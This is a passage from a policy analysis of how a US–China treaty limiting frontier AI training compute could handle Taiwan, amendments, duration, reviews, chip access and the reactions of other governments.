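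> The UN Secretary-General is the depositary. A separate customs territory that makes AI chips may accept the duties in this treaty by written declaration. Its declaration does not affect any party's position on its legal status.

The phrase "separate customs territory" comes from trade law. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization under that description in January 2002. Beijing accepted this because China had joined three weeks earlier and the description did not imply statehood. Scher and colleagues prefer the precedent of the IAEA's inspections in Taiwan, and suggest either a similar arrangement or a declaration by Taiwan that it considers itself bound by the treaty.

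Both precedents rest on the assumption that Taiwan has more to gain from the arrangement than anyone else. That was true of nuclear inspections in the 1970s, but American companies now rely on Taiwan for chips. Taiwan's government could demand a major concession in return for admitting inspectors to TSMC's factories, perhaps a seat at meetings that Beijing would not want it to attend.

Information sharing would be another obstacle. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the inspecting body to pass everything it learns to both the United States and China, and Taiwan is unlikely to accept inspections whose findings go to Beijing. A workable version would probably have the inspecting body keep the details to itself and tell the parties only whether TSMC's output matched its declared sales.

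China could also argue that its own signature already covered Taiwan. But Beijing would then be responsible for factories it does not control, which might make it more willing to leave the question vague.

### Amending a limit that weakens by itself

If a founding power blocks an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban on building a bomb stays as strict as before. But a fixed limit on training compute in an AI treaty would get looser every year as methods improved. After five years at the estimated rate, a permitted run could achieve what would have taken 243 times as many calculations when the limit was set. A drafting power that wanted a weaker rule could therefore get one by vetoing updates to the limit.

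The drafters could reverse the default:

> Amendments need a majority of the parties, including the United States and China, and bind the parties that accept them. The limit on training falls by two thirds each year unless two thirds of the parties, including the United States and China, vote for a different figure.

The first sentence combines the test ban's founding veto with the Outer Space Treaty's rule that an amendment binds only those that accept it. The second has a looser precedent in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, if majorities of both developing and other countries agree. No single country can veto the change, which binds every party. This worked partly because industry had found substitutes for the chemicals, whereas an AI company has no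 obvious substitute for a larger training run.

The falling limit may also become hard to enforce. A limit of 10²⁶ would take 100,000 H100s a month to reach, but within five years it would drop so far that about 400 could reach it in the same time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 such chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They would therefore also restrict research into better methods, so that the limit could fall more slowly. They admit this is controversial. Research would also be harder to check than chips, and the restrictions would bind universities even in countries with no frontier developers.

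It might be better to let joining states vote on technical questions that do not threaten either power, such as how to count chips or what an incident report should contain. Scher and colleagues would leave such details to a technical body whose decisions the council could veto. In an emergency, the body's director could change the limits immediately, but the change would last only thirty days unless the council agreed to it.

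### A fixed term

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term gave joining states their best moment of influence in 1995. An AI treaty could create such moments more often:

> This treaty lasts for five years. It continues for a further five if two thirds of the parties, including the United States and China, vote to extend it.

Finke proposes that the treaty last five years, with any extension being shorter. He would not end it if the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing it. He also mentions letting a chosen group of signatories make that decision, which would take the vote away from most joining states. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last indefinitely.

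The threat to let a treaty lapse works only if the drafting powers want to keep it. They wanted to keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 because it restrained other countries far more than it restrained them. A limit on large training runs would mainly restrain American and Chinese companies. If it expired, those companies could resume racing, while most joining states would have nothing to resume. Finke also points out that developers who expected the treaty to end would use its last years to prepare.

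The chip-making states could gain more from a time limit that applied only to their own duties. The Netherlands and South Korea might agree to refuse sales to states outside the treaty for five years at a time, while the limits on AI training had no end date. The United States and China would then need their agreement again every five years.

The treaty would also need a withdrawal clause, and proposals differ on its terms. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require three months' notice. Finke suggests four, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and a party should have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. He would drop the clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues want a year's notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. No Cold War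 treaty in this group required anything similar. A government unsure about joining would probably see that condition as a good reason to wait.

### Reviews

> The parties meet every year. Each party with more than 10,000 AI chips reports on its compliance and answers questions from the others in open session. The parties may adopt findings of fact by a two-thirds majority.

The yearly meeting is based on the Biological Weapons Convention's exchange of information, and the questioning is based on the plan that the nuclear-weapon states weakened at the 2026 review conference. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years, instead of the five usual for nuclear weapons. At the estimated rate of progress, however, reaching a given level of AI ability after three years would take only a twenty-seventh of the computation needed at the start.

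Findings adopted by majority vote would avoid the consensus rule that caused the last three nuclear reviews to fail. They would not force either power to do anything, so both might tolerate them.

States joining the treaty would have trouble knowing what to ask, because AI companies keep their strongest models internal, whereas outsiders can estimate the number of nuclear warheads fairly well. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues guarantees a full copy of the inspectors' information only to the United States and China. Other parties would need a right to at least a summary, or an independent scientific panel that could see the full information.

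### What joining states would get

Parties that accept monitoring may buy AI chips from one another without quotas. No party sells them to a state outside the treaty. The United States and China each reserve 2 per cent of the computing power in their monitored data centres for parties with no large data centres of their own.

Belfield, like Scher and colleagues, would tie chip sales to monitoring from the beginning. This would avoid an old weakness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let states outside the treaty buy reactors. Chips also give suppliers more lasting influence than reactors did because, as Belfield explains, a stockpile of chips goes out of date within a few years.

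The United States would find this clause hard to accept, because China would be one of the parties entitled to buy. Washington would have to give up its current export controls in return for monitoring. Scher and colleagues try to make this easier to accept by treating chip-making equipment differently. Every transfer of it would need the council's consent, so Washington could still keep ASML's best machines out of China. But the same rule would let Beijing block ASML's sales to TSMC or to an American factory. The Dutch government, which now decides on such licences itself, would be handing that decision to two other countries, including China, the main target of its restrictions.

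The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. A cap would directly reduce business for Taiwan and South Korea, and cheaper access to chips would not make up for the loss. They would be more likely to want guaranteed orders, compensation or a place on the council.

Access to models is a weaker inducement. Anyone can already download good open-weight models, and a country that received the files of a better one could keep them after leaving the treaty. The drafting powers could instead offer access over the internet, which they could cut off, but this would create the kind of dependence many states are trying to avoid. Reserved computing time has the same drawback, but it is easier to verify than the vague promise of nuclear cooperation in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a government can check whether it has received its 2 per cent.

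Belfield concedes that a chip agreement could draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides states into two classes. He expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in particular to resent limits on their purchases. A US–China treaty would probably cause wider resentment, because the two countries furthest ahead in AI would also decide who else could buy chips.

### How other governments see a two-power deal

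At a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Its foreign minister also called keeping human judgement and control the top priority. Pakistan objected to losing access to technology, so a treaty that offered chips might partly satisfy it.

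Every government can take part in the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 along with a scientific panel of forty experts. The first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States and China could present a draft treaty there and hear objections, as earlier drafters did in the Geneva committee. But neither the dialogue nor the panel covers military uses, and the dialogue has no power to write binding rules. The United States also opposed the panel's appointment, and President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

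China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Sputnik reported that at least eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month. Apart from China, none of the signatories the two agencies name makes advanced AI chips, and Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy joined.

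Xi Jinping presented the global AI cooperation organisation as a response to the call of the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said at its launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". It would be awkward for Beijing to follow that with a treaty drafted by only two countries. But China could use the organisation to bring in states that Washington could not, much as Moscow and Washington each brought their own allies into the test ban, though the organisation's members might expect to see the text first.

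Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the British presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a broader pact, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check them, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in December. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise, a benefit Britain can provide without selling them chips.

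The British announcement is about principles and standards, not a treaty. Britain will put international agreement ahead of a law of its own (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so it cannot yet point to domestic rules as a model. Burnham has pitched the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). Beijing may doubt this because he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same week (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026).

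The G20 includes Japan, South Korea, France, India and Saudi Arabia. The Netherlands belongs only through the European Union, and Taiwan is not a member. Britain's first task in the G20 will be to get agreement on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by Politico. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), middle powers increasingly recognise that they need to cooperate on AI. If several of them adopted the same standards, they would have something to bargain with when the United States and China presented a joint text.

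Other states would not be able to replace a US–China treaty on AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Britain was in a similar position when the superpowers dropped the investigation procedure from its draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that wants independent checks in an AI treaty would be wise to build support for them before the United States and China agree on a text.
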